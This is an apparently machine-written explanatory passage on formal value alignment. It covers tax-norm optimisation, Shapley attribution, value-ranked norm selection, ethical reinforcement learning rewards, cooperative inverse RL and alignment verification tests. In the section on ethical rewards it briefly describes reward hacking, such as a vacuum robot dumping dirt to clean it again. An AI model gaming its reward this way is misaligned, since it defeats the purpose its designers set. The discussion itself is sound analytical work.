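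A modeller can also report the whole table and leave the decision to whoever has the authority to make it. In the camera example, the four numbers show that Anna and Ben each gained one thing and lost another, which a single score of -1 or 0 does not show. But with 876 people and five values, the table has 4,380 entries, so someone has to summarise it. An automated system that must act at once also cannot wait for a council to decide. Abia and colleagues consider deliberation as an alternative to calculation. Discussion can produce compromises that no formula would find, but it is slow and prone to groupthink and polarisation, and its outcome depends on who takes part.

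Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that each AI system should follow its own normative standards, suited to its social role and negotiated by the people it affects. Anna and Ben may never agree on how much equality matters, but they could still agree that tax software should apply the same rules to everyone, keep records confidential and explain its decisions. A program can check some of these standards without weighing one resident's values against another's.

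When people negotiate an agreement, those with more power or more time can get better terms, and those with nothing to lose if talks break down can hold out. If the residents fail to agree and instead vote on three or more competing standards, Arrow's theorem applies to the vote.

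## Choosing the norms that serve the values best

So far someone has always proposed the rules, and the formulas have only compared them. But a tax code contains rates and fines that can take endless combinations of settings, and the best combination may be one that nobody has thought of. A degree of alignment gives every combination a score, so a computer can search for the highest. Montes and Sierra write the task as

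$$N^* = \underset{N \in \mathcal{N}}{\arg\max}\; \mathsf{Algn}_{N,V}$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of normative systems under consideration and $V$ is the set of values. To define $\mathcal{N}$, the designer writes the norms with their numbers left blank and sets limits on what may go into each blank. The search then fills in the blanks.

### Four norms and twelve numbers

In the tax model of Montes and Sierra, 190 agents always pay and ten always try to evade. In every round the model ranks the 200 agents by wealth and divides them into five equal groups. Four norms govern what happens next:

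| Norm | Numbers to choose | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | A tax rate on current wealth for each fifth | 0 to 100% |
| Redistribution | The share of the common fund that goes to each fifth | Must add up to 100% |
| Detection | The chance of catching an evader in a round | 0 to 50% |
| Fines | The extra fraction that a caught evader pays | 0 to 100% |

The taxes and fines go into the common fund, which earns 5% before the money goes back to the agents, including evaders. Montes and Sierra cap the detection rate at 50% to imitate the difficulties real tax authorities face. Equality depends on the Gini index, and fairness depends on the share of evaders in the poorest fifth. Both are scored in the final state, which here is the state after ten rounds.

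The search uses a genetic algorithm, which imitates breeding. It starts with 100 random sets of twelve numbers and simulates each set 500 times to estimate its alignment. It then draws two sets at random and keeps the better one as a parent, finds a second parent in the same way, and mixes their numbers to produce offspring. The five best sets of each generation replace the five worst offspring, so the best score never falls. *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2021), an earlier version of the work, justifies this choice on the grounds that a genetic algorithm needs only the scores. Faster methods follow the slope of the score as the numbers change, which is hard to obtain from a simulation.

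The search found these norms, with the fifths listed from poorest to richest:

| Target | Tax rates (%) | Shares of the fund (%) | Detection | Fine | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 44% | 61% | 0.95 |
| Fairness | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 45% | 56% | 0.93 |
| Both (product) | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59 | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10 | 31% | 77% | 0.66 |

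Without any norms, equality scores 0.34 and fairness -0.59, so the improvement is large. But "optimal" here means the best the search had found when it stopped. It stops when a candidate scores above 0.9, after 500 generations, or after 50 generations without progress.

Very different taxes can pass that threshold. Suppose the authorities take 100% of everyone's wealth in every round, return it in equal shares, and catch half the evaders. All 190 honest agents then have the same amount, and only the evaders who have escaped recently have more. The equality score is about 0.91, so the search would have accepted total confiscation if it had found it first. Confiscation has no drawbacks in this model. The agents don't work less when taxes rise, and higher taxes make this society richer because only the common fund earns interest.

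### Fairness by impoverishment

The norms for fairness look odd for a system meant to punish evasion, because they set the lowest of the three fines. They still put about 96% of the evaders in the poorest fifth, through means other than the fine.

According to Montes and Sierra, evaders who escape detection rise into the richer groups. The norms therefore take about 70% of the wealth of everyone in the top two fifths and give the largest share of the fund to the middle, where most agents are honest. Caught evaders fall into the poorest fifth, which pays almost no tax and receives only 2% of the fund, so they stay there. Honest agents in the rich and poor groups are treated the same as the evaders there. Many of them lose heavily, and most end up in the lower half of the wealth range.

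Few people would call this fair, but it scores 0.93 because the grounding counts where ten people end up and leaves out the other 190. That may do little harm when comparing two ordinary tax codes, since a code that catches more evaders will usually leave more of them poor. But a search over thousands of codes favours whatever raises the score, including codes that score well without serving the value. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, often summarised as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure".

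Subtracting points for every honest agent in the poorest fifth doesn't fix the problem. The poorest fifth always has 40 members, so the number of evaders in it determines the number of honest agents, and counting the honest agents adds no information. If all ten evaders are in it, the other 30 members are honest. A measure based on rank can't detect that everyone in a group has become poorer. The designer would have to use amounts of money, for example by rejecting any system that leaves an honest agent with less than 20 units.

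Montes and Sierra recommend a cycle of searching for norms, inspecting the result and revising the choices behind it. They offer two tools for the inspection, one to show which norms produced the score and another to show what happened to the values left out of the target.

### Which norm did the work

Norms depend on each other. A fine is useless if the authorities never catch anyone, so its contribution can't be measured by looking at it alone. Montes and Sierra borrow a solution from cooperative game theory, the Shapley value, which divides the proceeds of teamwork among the members of the team. (The "value" here is a number, not a moral standard.) Starting from no norms, add the norms one at a time and note how much each addition changes the alignment. A norm's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the possible orders:

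$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{N' \subseteq N \setminus \{n_i\}} \frac{|N'|!\,(|N|-|N'|-1)!}{|N|!}\left(\mathsf{Algn}_{N' \cup \{n_i\},v} - \mathsf{Algn}_{N',v}\right)$$

Suppose a fine alone has no effect on fairness, detection alone raises it by 0.2 because caught evaders have to pay their taxes, and the two together raise it by 1.2. If detection comes first, it contributes 0.2 and the fine contributes 1. If the fine comes first, it contributes 0 and detection contributes 1.2. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 0.7 for detection and 0.5 for the fine, which add up to the joint gain of 1.2.

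These are the published values, each for the norms optimised for that target:

| Target | Collection | Redistribution | Detection | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Fairness | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Both | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

The second row could have warned the designer. Redistribution affects honest agents and evaders alike, yet it contributes as much to "fairness" as detection does. The zero in the last row doesn't mean that collection is irrelevant. Montes and Sierra show that zero proves irrelevance only if adding a norm never lowers the score, and of these three systems only the one for equality meets that condition. (The last row adds up to 0.83, although their appendix gives the total as 0.88.)

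The first row is harder to believe, because it attributes nearly all of the effect on equality to collection and almost none to redistribution. Montes and Sierra conclude that the wealth distribution shrinks right after collection, but taking a similar percentage from everyone hardly changes their relative wealth. For example, if five groups have average wealth of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, the Gini index of these averages is 0.32. When the optimal norms for equality are applied once, ignoring evaders, collection lowers the index to 0.31 and redistribution then lowers it to 0.21.

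The explanation is how Montes and Sierra remove a norm. They replace its numbers with those of a baseline, which has to leave everyone's wealth unchanged. Their baseline collects nothing, catches nobody, and divides the fund into five equal shares. Removing redistribution therefore leaves the fund divided equally, so the 0.03 measures only how much better the optimal shares are than equal ones.

The requirement doesn't single out this baseline either. If nobody pays anything, the fund is empty, and it makes no difference who would have received it. A baseline that gives the whole fund to the richest fifth meets the requirement equally well, but it reverses the result. For the five groups and one round, with only these two norms, the Shapley values come out as follows:

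| Redistribution in the baseline | Collection | Redistribution |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Everything to the richest fifth | -0.03 | 0.25 |

Montes and Sierra admit they have no systematic way to find a baseline. A designer who wants to know which norm matters should first decide what to assume would happen without it, and perhaps try more than one assumption.

### Compatible values

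The second tool scores the norms on the values that were not part of the target. Montes and Sierra call a set of values compatible to degree $d$ under a normative system if the system's alignment with each of them is at least $d$. The highest such degree is simply the lowest of the alignments. They also search for the system that makes this minimum as high as possible, and it appears in the last row:

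| Norms optimised for | Equality | Fairness | Degree of compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.95 | -0.28 | -0.28 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Both (product) | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Compatibility | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The norms for equality narrow the distribution but let most evaders become the richest people in it. Adding equality to the target reduces the collateral damage of the search for fairness. The norms for both values rely more on fines, which only evaders pay, and they give up 0.05 of fairness for 0.11 of equality. (The product rule fails when one of the scores is negative, but here both are positive.)

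It works only because equality happens to capture some of the harm that fairness misses. The system with the highest compatibility splits the population into two clusters, one above 50 units and one below, with all the evaders in the lower one. Its fine is 85%, the highest of the four, but fewer of its evaders end up in the poorest fifth than under the norms for both values, which have a lower fine and a lower chance of detection. Neither measure reflects the split into two classes. Capturing it would take another value, and someone would have to notice the problem before adding one.

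Maximising the minimum can also require a trade-off that many designers would reject. Compared with the norms for both values, the last system gains 0.03 in equality but loses 0.14 in fairness.

### Returning the trade-offs

In *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023) treat each value as a separate objective, so they don't have to choose the exchange rate in advance. They also adapt the tax model so that groups of agents have their own values alongside the government's. The government gives all these sets of values equal priority.

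Their search relies on Pareto dominance, the partial order that ranked tax rule A above B but left A and C unranked. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), which concerns an agent's policies, defines the Pareto front as the set left after removing every policy that another strictly dominates. None of the four systems in the last table dominates another, so all four would remain. A fifth system with 0.70 for equality and 0.80 for fairness would be removed, because the norms for both values score higher on each.

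Riad and colleagues apply four evolutionary algorithms to one scenario with two values and another with five. The algorithms differ mainly in how they rank candidates or break the problem into parts. Like the genetic algorithm, they breed better candidates from good ones, but they search for a range of trade-offs instead of a single best candidate.

The advantage is that people can see, before they decide, how much of one value they would lose by improving another. Someone who saw only the norms for fairness might accept them, but would probably hesitate on learning that a slightly lower fairness score would allow much more equality. However, this doesn't correct a grounding that captures its value only loosely. The system that impoverishes honest agents has the highest fairness score of the four, so it is on their Pareto front.

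The range also grows quickly with the number of values, because unranked pairs become more common. With five values, most candidates may remain after the comparison, but a government can enact only one.

All these searches also finish before the norms take effect. Montes and Sierra acknowledge that this suits systems whose members are known in advance, but not systems that members can join and leave. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes methods that create or revise norms while a system is running. One of them, by Riad and Golpayegani, uses a utility function built from the objectives of the system and its agents to guide which norms to adopt.

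### Selecting norms from a list

Many rules have no numbers to adjust. A border authority may simply have a list of proposals, such as requiring a passport or a customs form, and has to decide which to adopt. Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*, start from such a list and from a promotion function, which states how far each norm supports each value, from -1 to 1. No simulation takes place. They turn the ranking of the values into weights, multiply each support number by the weight of its value, and add up the results to get a score $u(n_i)$ for each norm. A program then solves

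$$\max \sum_i x_i\, u(n_i) \quad \text{with } x_i \in \{0,1\}$$

where $x_i = 1$ means that the authority adopts norm $n_i$.

If two norms contradict each other, the consistency constraint $x_i + x_j \leq 1$ lets the program select at most one of them. The same constraint applies if either norm could replace the other, or if one covers the other, as a norm requiring a form from all travellers covers one requiring it from locals. The authority can also set a budget and have the program weigh the cost of the norms against their support for values. The problem is hard in theory because the number of possible subsets doubles with every norm, but standard software solved test cases with 5,000 norms in about four minutes. Serramia and colleagues suggest using the method on a French website where citizens had submitted 1,411 proposals for laws.

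Their example shows how much the best choice of norms depends on the inputs. One norm lets everyone cross the border freely, which fully promotes free movement and fully demotes safety. Four others require a passport check or various forms, which fully promotes safety and fully demotes free movement. The society prefers free movement, so we can give it a weight of 2 and safety a weight of 1. Free crossing then scores $2 - 1 = 1$ and each of the others scores $-2 + 1 = -1$, so the best choice is to adopt only the free-crossing norm.

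The published answer is free crossing with a form for either locals or visitors, which scores 0. It is correct only if demotions don't count, as in a forerunner of the paper, *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (2017), which lists only promotions for the same airport. The combination is also strange, since it lets everyone cross without doing anything else but makes some of them fill in a form. The constraints permit it because free crossing is listed as contradicting the passport check and the general form, but not the two narrower forms. *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* adds the missing contradictions.

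That paper also corrects a fault by which a less preferred value can win because more norms promote it. Its airport example has six safety norms and still only one for free movement. If only promotions count, free crossing scores 2 and each safety norm scores 1. A passport requirement, a security check and a customs form are consistent with one another, so they can be adopted together for a score of 3. The program therefore chooses safety, although the society prefers free movement.

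The solution is to use only the ranking. A norm that supports a more preferred value must outweigh all the norms below it combined, so its weight is 1 plus the sum of all the lower weights. The six safety norms get 1 each and free crossing gets 7, so free crossing outweighs their total of 6. If two more norms supported an even more important value, each would get $1 + 7 + 6 = 14$. The paper proves that a program with these weights always finds the same winner as ranking all the subsets directly, which would mean ranking 128 subsets for just seven norms.

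But the number of proposals still matters when two values are equally important, because all seven norms then get a weight of 1 and the three safety norms win again. Whoever drafts the list can therefore favour a value by proposing more norms for it. The ranking method also records only which values a norm promotes, so a norm that slightly promotes the most important value and severely harms all the others still comes first.

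### Where the promotion numbers come from

In the earlier papers, the authority simply supplies the promotion function. Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, derive it from judgements about actions. For each value $v$ and action $a$, someone states how praiseworthy it is to perform the action, $\alpha^+_v(a)$, and how praiseworthy it is to skip it, $\alpha^-_v(a)$. Both numbers run from -1 for blameworthy to 1 for praiseworthy, and they can't both be positive or both negative. An obligation to perform the action then promotes the value to the degree

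$$\frac{\alpha^+_v(a) - \alpha^-_v(a)}{2}$$

Prohibiting an act gets the same score as requiring it, but with the opposite sign. Permitting it gets a fraction of that score, and the authority chooses the fraction. The formula distinguishes duties from good deeds that nobody has to do. If an act is fully praiseworthy and skipping it is fully blameworthy, requiring it scores 1. If skipping it is neutral, requiring it scores 0.5.

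Their example concerns agents who find rubbish in their way. The values are civility and timeliness, and civility ranks higher, which gives it a weight of 2 against 1. The permission gets the full number:

| Norm | Civility | Timeliness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents must clean up rubbish in their way | 0.4 | -0.5 | 0.3 |
| Agents must clean up all rubbish they see | 0.5 | -1 | 0 |
| Agents may kick rubbish out of their way | -1 | 1 | -1 |

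Each pair of these norms is contradictory or redundant, so the program can choose only one, and it chooses the first.

The weights of 2 and 1 come from a convention for turning ranks into numbers. The stated ranking is only that civility matters more than timeliness. If civility has weight $r$ and timeliness keeps weight 1, the first norm scores $0.4r - 0.5$ and the second $0.5r - 1$. Any $r$ above 1 fits the ranking, but the best choice depends on its value. Between 1 and 1.25, every norm scores below zero, so it is best to have none. Between 1.25 and 5, the first norm is best. Above 5, the second is best, and agents must clean up everything in sight.

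Serramia and colleagues also apply the method to Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic. They use the same European survey as Lera-Leri and colleagues, and the same two values, religiosity and permissiveness. The candidate norms permit or prohibit the same two actions, adoption by same-sex couples and divorce. The weight of religiosity is the share of the population that is religious, and its judgement of an action is religious people's average opinion of that action. The weight and judgements of permissiveness are calculated in the same way from everyone else. The program selects norms that permit both actions in Sweden and the Czech Republic and prohibit both in Albania.

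In this case the values don't affect the result. For adoption in Sweden, the calculation is $0.31 \times 0.44 + 0.69 \times 0.61 = 0.56$. This weights each group's average opinion by its share of the population, so the result is the average opinion of all Swedes. An official could have reached the same decision without the values, by averaging the answers to the survey question and permitting whatever scored above zero. Serramia and colleagues present the case as an illustration. The method would be a bad way to decide whether a minority may adopt children, because it gives the minority no protection from what most people think of them.

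### Outcomes or judgements

Montes and Sierra object that the promotion function in the earlier papers encodes a norm's support for a value "without further justification". They call this view implicitly deontological, meaning that it judges rules apart from their results. They think the only way to find out whether a norm supports a value is to examine its outcomes.

Serramia and colleagues start from the ethics literature, where a norm promotes a value if it requires or permits actions that are good by the standard of that value, or forbids actions that are bad. On this view, the judgement of the action justifies the norm, and their 2023 paper makes that judgement explicit. They describe their method as "inherently utilitarian" because it adds everything up, and they list this among its limitations, so the label "deontological" doesn't fit it well.

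The example of Anna's tax supports the first side. Most people would judge that paying a 20% tax serves equality, so a promotion function would give the norm a positive score. But when the authorities caught only one evader in ten, the tax widened the gap between Anna and Ben. Promotion functions also score each norm separately and add up the results, so a fine gets full credit even if nobody enforces it, whereas the simulation gives an unenforced fine no credit.

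The example of the tax office that opens private letters favours human judgement over simulation. If the state of the world contains only bank balances, a simulation cannot detect anything wrong with the act, but a person asked to judge it would immediately give it a negative score. Similarly, few people would approve of the fairness norms that take 72% of an honest person's wealth because some evaders may have the same amount. But that judgement came after the search had produced the 72%. Nobody can judge every combination of twelve numbers in advance, so promotion functions work best with short lists of definite rules.

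Separating the two kinds of claim resolves part of the dispute. "A security check promotes safety" is a prediction, and moral conviction can't make it true. "Opening private letters is wrong" is a moral judgement, which a simulation can't refute. It therefore makes sense to test the first kind of claim against outcomes and use the second kind to limit which norms the search may propose.

Montes and Sierra's method can already impose such limits through the range it allows for each number. A designer who believed that no tax should take more than half of anyone's wealth in one round could enforce this by capping collection at 50%. Of the four systems Montes and Sierra found, only the one for equality would meet that cap.

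## Checking the agent's own policy

A good score for a norm doesn't determine what a particular agent will do, since with the same 20% tax in place, Anna could declare her income or hide it. Evaluating the agent therefore requires scoring its policy. The policy supplies the probabilities of the agent's actions, so the modeller no longer has to assume that people choose at random. But the policy also has to be compared with something. Researchers have built definitions that compare it with the other policies the agent might have followed, the duties that apply to the agent, or what a particular person would have wanted it to do.

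### When no agent can improve its own score

In their 2020 paper, Montes and Sierra separated norms from strategies, which belong to the agent and tell it what to do next, given the history of the game. They call a combination of strategies an alignment equilibrium if no agent can raise its own alignment by changing only its own strategy:

$$\mathsf{Algn}^i_v(e_i^*, e_{-i}^*) \;\geq\; \mathsf{Algn}^i_v(e_i, e_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every strategy } e_i$$

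Here $e_i$ is agent $i$'s strategy and $e_{-i}$ is everyone else's. The idea comes from the Nash equilibrium of game theory, in which no player can get a higher payoff by changing only their own strategy. If the game lasts one round and the preferences are the payoffs, the two concepts are the same. A combination of strategies has Pareto-optimal alignment if no other combination would raise one agent's alignment without lowering another's.

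They tested both ideas on the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, without taxes. Equality depends on the Gini index of the players' totals. Personal gain scores -1, -1/3, 1/3 or 1 for a round in which the player earns 0, 3, 6 or 9. Each player cooperates with a fixed probability, $a$ for $\alpha$ and $b$ for $\beta$, and $\alpha$'s expected score for gain works out as

$$\frac{4b - 2a - 1}{3}$$

$\alpha$ loses by cooperating whatever $\beta$ does, so if $\alpha$ values gain, it always defects. If $\beta$ values equality, its best reply is also to defect, because that keeps the two equal. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium for this pair of values.

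| Strategies | $\alpha$'s score for gain | $\beta$'s score for equality |
|---|---|---|
| Both always defect (equilibrium) | -0.33 | 1 |
| Both always cooperate | 0.33 | 1 |
| $\alpha$ always defects, $\beta$ always cooperates | 1 | -1 |

If both cooperated, $\alpha$ would do better and $\beta$ would lose nothing, but neither can bring this about alone. An alignment equilibrium is therefore stable but not necessarily good. Pareto optimality doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. The last row is Pareto optimal because any change that helps $\beta$ takes something from $\alpha$, yet $\beta$ gets nothing.

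Montes and Sierra report that when both players value equality, every pair of equal probabilities of cooperating is an equilibrium. This claim is too broad. If $\beta$ cooperates 90% of the time, $\alpha$ scores about 0.78 by doing the same and about 0.83 by always cooperating. As with the taxes, equal expected totals don't make each game equal. $\alpha$ chooses differently from $\beta$ in 18% of rounds if it copies $\beta$'s probability, but in only 10% if it always cooperates. The claim does hold at the two extremes, because players who both always cooperate or both always defect score a perfect 1.

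Giving one player a strategy with memory can change the outcome, and the result depends on which value that player holds. Suppose $\alpha$ values equality and plays tit-for-tat, while $\beta$ values gain and cooperates with a fixed probability. Each time $\beta$ cooperates, $\alpha$ cooperates in the next round, which is worth more to $\beta$ than what it gave up. So $\beta$ does best by always cooperating, and the two strategies are in equilibrium. But if the values are swapped, $\alpha$ prefers a strategy that mostly defects, and both players end up defecting.

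*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) also concludes that dependence on history is what allows mutual cooperation to become an equilibrium. In its version of the game, the players receive a total of 2 for mutual defection and 6 for mutual cooperation.

A designer can also change the payoffs. A fine of more than 3 for each defection would make cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does. Montes and Sierra leave the effect of norms on equilibria to later work, and they have not established when an alignment equilibrium exists. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes the Stackelberg equilibrium, which suits the relation between an authority and the people it governs. One side moves first and picks the policy that works best given how the other side will respond. Anna keeps 80 if she declares her income and $100 - 70p$ on average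 if she hides it, where $p$ is the chance of detection. An authority that wants her to declare has to raise $p$ above 2/7, or about 29%.

### Duties and praise

An equilibrium takes each agent's own values as given, so it provides no basis for criticising a player who cares only about gain. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) give a definition with an outside standard in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*. Their definition, like the promotion formula of Serramia and colleagues, separates duties from good deeds that nobody has to do. A list of norms alone can't describe such deeds, so they give a moral value $v$ two parts, $\langle N_v, E_v\rangle$.

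The normative part $N_v$ is a set of norms that prohibit, permit or oblige particular actions. The evaluative part $E_v$ scores actions from -1 (very blameworthy) to 1 (very praiseworthy). The two parts must be consistent, so a prohibited action must have a negative score and an obligatory action must not. The norms also must not contradict one another, which excludes true moral dilemmas.

In the example, two agents are on a street on their way to work, and one finds rubbish blocking its path. It can throw the rubbish aside, which is quick but may hit the other agent, or carry it to a bin, which takes longer. Under the value of civility, hitting someone is prohibited and scores -1, while using the bin scores 1. Throwing the rubbish where nobody is standing is permitted.

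A policy counts as ethical, or value-aligned, if it never breaks a norm and earns as much praise as any policy can:

$$V_N^{\pi} = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad V_E^{\pi} = \max_{\pi'} V_E^{\pi'}$$

$V_N$ and $V_E$ are the discounted totals of two rewards. The normative reward $R_N$ is -1 for each norm the agent violates, either by doing something prohibited or by failing to do something obligatory when it could. The evaluative reward $R_E$ is $\max(0, E_v(a))$, so only praiseworthy acts count. A blameworthy but permitted act is not penalised, to avoid restricting the agent further. All violations carry the same penalty, because the reward does not depend on how blameworthy a prohibited act is. A designer who thinks that hitting someone with rubbish is worse than dropping it has to add that difference separately.

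The agent also has its own goal, with reward $R_0$. In the street example, it gets 20 for reaching work and -1 for each step before that. The ethical policy that serves this goal best is called ethical-optimal. Under this policy, the agent bins the rubbish and then gets to work as fast as possible.

### How much ethics has to weigh

Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a single reward, so Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues combine the parts into $R_0 + w_e(R_N + R_E)$. If the ethical weight $w_e$ is too low, the agent will earn more reward by throwing rubbish at people. The researchers look for the smallest weight that prevents this, to change the agent's original task as little as possible.

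They first compute the convex hull, which here means the policies that are best for at least one positive weight. There are three such policies in the street. I call the middle one "compliant", though the paper's term is "regimented".

| Policy | Own goal | Ethical total | $w_e=0$ | $w_e=5$ | $w_e=6$ | $w_e=7.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical: throws the rubbish regardless | 4.67 | -0.50 | **4.67** | **2.17** | 1.67 | 1.12 |
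| Compliant: never hits anyone | 1.43 | 0.12 | 1.43 | 2.03 | **2.15** | 2.282 |
| Ethical: always uses the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 1.79 | 2.03 | **2.294** |

The ethical policy has to beat the policy on the hull with the next-highest ethical total, which is the compliant one:

$$0.59 + 0.24\,w_e > 1.43 + 0.12\,w_e \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad w_e > \frac{1.43-0.59}{0.24-0.12} = 7$$

At weights between about 5.2 and 7, the agent chooses the compliant policy, under which it stops hitting people but doesn't always clean up. Comparing the ethical policy only with the unethical one would give a threshold of about 5.5, a weight at which the agent would still choose the compliant policy instead of the ethical one.

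To check this, they set the weight to 7.1 and trained an agent for 5,000 iterations with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Its scores settled at those of the ethical policy in fewer than 1,500 episodes. One passage gives the weight as 0.71, which must be a misprint, since the unethical policy wins at that weight. The experiment confirms the calculation in a very small world, with one learner and another agent whose behaviour is fixed.

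The weight of 7 depends on the agent's discount factor, so it doesn't measure how important civility is. The discount factor is 0.7, so a reward that comes four steps later counts for only $0.7^4 = 0.24$, which matches the ethical policy's total. The other published scores also fit this reading, with the unethical agent spending three steps at -1 before it reaches work and the ethical one spending five. If the same three policies were still the only candidates, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would need a weight of only about 3.6. A designer who sets the weight without knowing the discount factor may therefore get it wrong.

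At 7.1 the ethical policy leads by only 0.012, so an agent that learns slightly imperfectly could easily end up with the compliant one. In practice it would be wise to use a value well above the minimum.

### What the theorems require

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that if at least one ethical policy exists, every policy that maximises $R_N + R_E$ is ethical. They also prove that if, in addition, the environment has finitely many states and actions, some finite weight makes every optimal policy ethical-optimal. The second proof works because any policy that serves the agent's own goal better than an ethical-optimal policy earns less total reward once the weight is high enough. Since there are finitely many such policies, one weight is enough for all of them.

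The existence condition, which they describe as "ought implies can", requires more than the ability to obey the norms. The same policy must break no norm *and* earn the highest praise available to any agent, including those that break norms. Suppose a robot can bin one piece of rubbish without bothering anybody, or three if it shoves someone out of the way, and shoving is prohibited. Ignoring discounting, the polite policy scores 1 and the shoving policy scores $3 - 1 = 2$. No policy here is ethical by the definition, and the combined reward favours the shove. A more natural condition would require the most praise that an agent can earn without breaking a norm, but then the penalty for each violation would have to exceed 2 for the combined reward to favour the polite policy.

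Rewarding praiseworthy acts one at a time carries another risk. In a well-known example, a vacuum robot gets a reward for each piece of dirt it cleans up, so its best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again. Similarly, if an agent were rewarded for each piece of rubbish it put in the bin and could take the rubbish back out, its best policy would be to keep removing and replacing it.

The guarantee also covers only what the agent has learned by the end of training. While it is learning, the agent can break norms and is penalised for doing so. It may therefore throw rubbish in early episodes, which is harmless in a simulation but not on a real street.

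The original method handles one moral value. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues extend it to several values ranked by priority. Their example is an autonomous vehicle with the values of safety, achievement (the vehicle's own objective) and comfort. The vehicle learns different behaviour when the ranking changes. Because its own objective is ranked with the other values, a designer can put safety ahead of arriving on time without having to put comfort ahead of it too. The researchers also use an artificial environment to measure how the amount of computation needed for the guarantee changes as they add values.

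### One reward for the human and the robot

Other researchers assume that a person has a reward function, which describes what she wants in every situation, and judge the machine by that function instead of by a list of duties.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines value alignment as a game between a human and a robot. A parameter $\theta$, drawn at random at the start, describes what the human wants. Only the human sees $\theta$, but both players know the distribution it is drawn from. In every round, both observe the state, choose their actions, see what the other did, and receive the same reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes the expected total reward.

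The robot shares the human's reward without adopting her desires. If it notices that she wants coffee in the morning, it should make her some, not start wanting coffee itself. The robot benefits from learning what she wants, so it has a reason to ask and she has a reason to teach it.

Their office example shows the difference this makes. A human and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and each staple is worth $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is between 0 and 1. The human goes first and can make two items in total. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. If it knew $\theta$, it would make only paperclips when $\theta$ is above 5/9, only staples when $\theta$ is below 4/9, and 50 of each in between.

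Suppose $\theta$ is 0.52, and the robot initially considers every value equally likely. If she acts as though the robot weren't there, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04 to her. The robot concludes that $\theta$ is somewhere above 0.5 and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she gets only 1, but the robot sees that she wants both kinds and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.04 to gain 3.2. (The better choice switches at $\theta = 51/92$, or about 0.554, where $2\theta + 90\theta$ equals $1 + 50$.)

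Under this definition, alignment is a property of the human and robot together, so the same robot can do well with a person who teaches it and badly with one who simply gets on with her work. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the optimal pair of policies is the best the two could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned $\theta$, and that real people and robots would not have this advantage.

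They also prove that finding the optimal pair simplifies to a problem for a single decision-maker with $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$ hidden states, and that the robot only has to remember its current belief about $\theta$. Larger games are still hard to solve. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) solves some, including a cooking task in which the human sometimes waits because picking up an ingredient would mislead the robot about the recipe. The paper describes alignment in the continuous real world as still far off.

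The parameter $\theta$ never changes during the game, which is a strong assumption about a person. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* drops this assumption and models the person's values as a hidden state that changes over time and that the machine observes only indirectly.

### A driving test for robots

Suppose someone delivers a robot and claims that it is aligned. The cooperative game describes how a robot could *become* aligned, but it gives the buyer no way to check. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, set out to design something like a driving test, a short list of questions that would work for any robot. They call a policy $\pi'$ $\epsilon$-value aligned in an environment if, in every state, it loses at most $\epsilon$ compared with the best policy by the human's reward $R$:

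$$V_R^*(s) - V_R^{\pi'}(s) \leq \epsilon \quad \text{for all } s \in S$$

If $\epsilon = 0$, the alignment is exact. The robot's policy must then be optimal under the human's reward, but the robot's own reward can differ from hers.

The basic test assumes that the robot is rational, meaning that it maximises some reward $R'$ of its own, and that both rewards are weighted sums of the same known features. Take software that files Anna's tax return. Let the features be the money she keeps and whether the return is honest (1 if it is, 0 if not), and let Anna's weights be 1 and 20. Declaring is then worth $80 + 20 = 100$ to her, and hiding is worth 93, with the original 10% chance of detection. The difference in features between the right action and the wrong one is $(80 - 93,\; 1 - 0) = (-13, 1)$, so software with weights $w_1'$ and $w_2'$ passes if

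$$-13\,w_1' + w_2' > 0$$

| Software's weights for money and honesty | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 20 | 7 | Pass |
| 1 and 15 | 2 | Pass |
| 1 and 10 | -3 | Fail |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | Fail |

The last row shows why the inequality is strict. Software that gives zero weight to everything might declare the income or hide it. A larger environment has one such comparison for every state and every pairing of a best action with a worse one, with the features added up over the future. Stacking these comparisons into a matrix $\Delta$ turns the test into $\Delta w' > 0$. Many of the matrix's rows are usually redundant, and Brown and colleagues remove them by linear programming. In a small grid world with an island, a goal and water, two questions were enough to check any rational robot.

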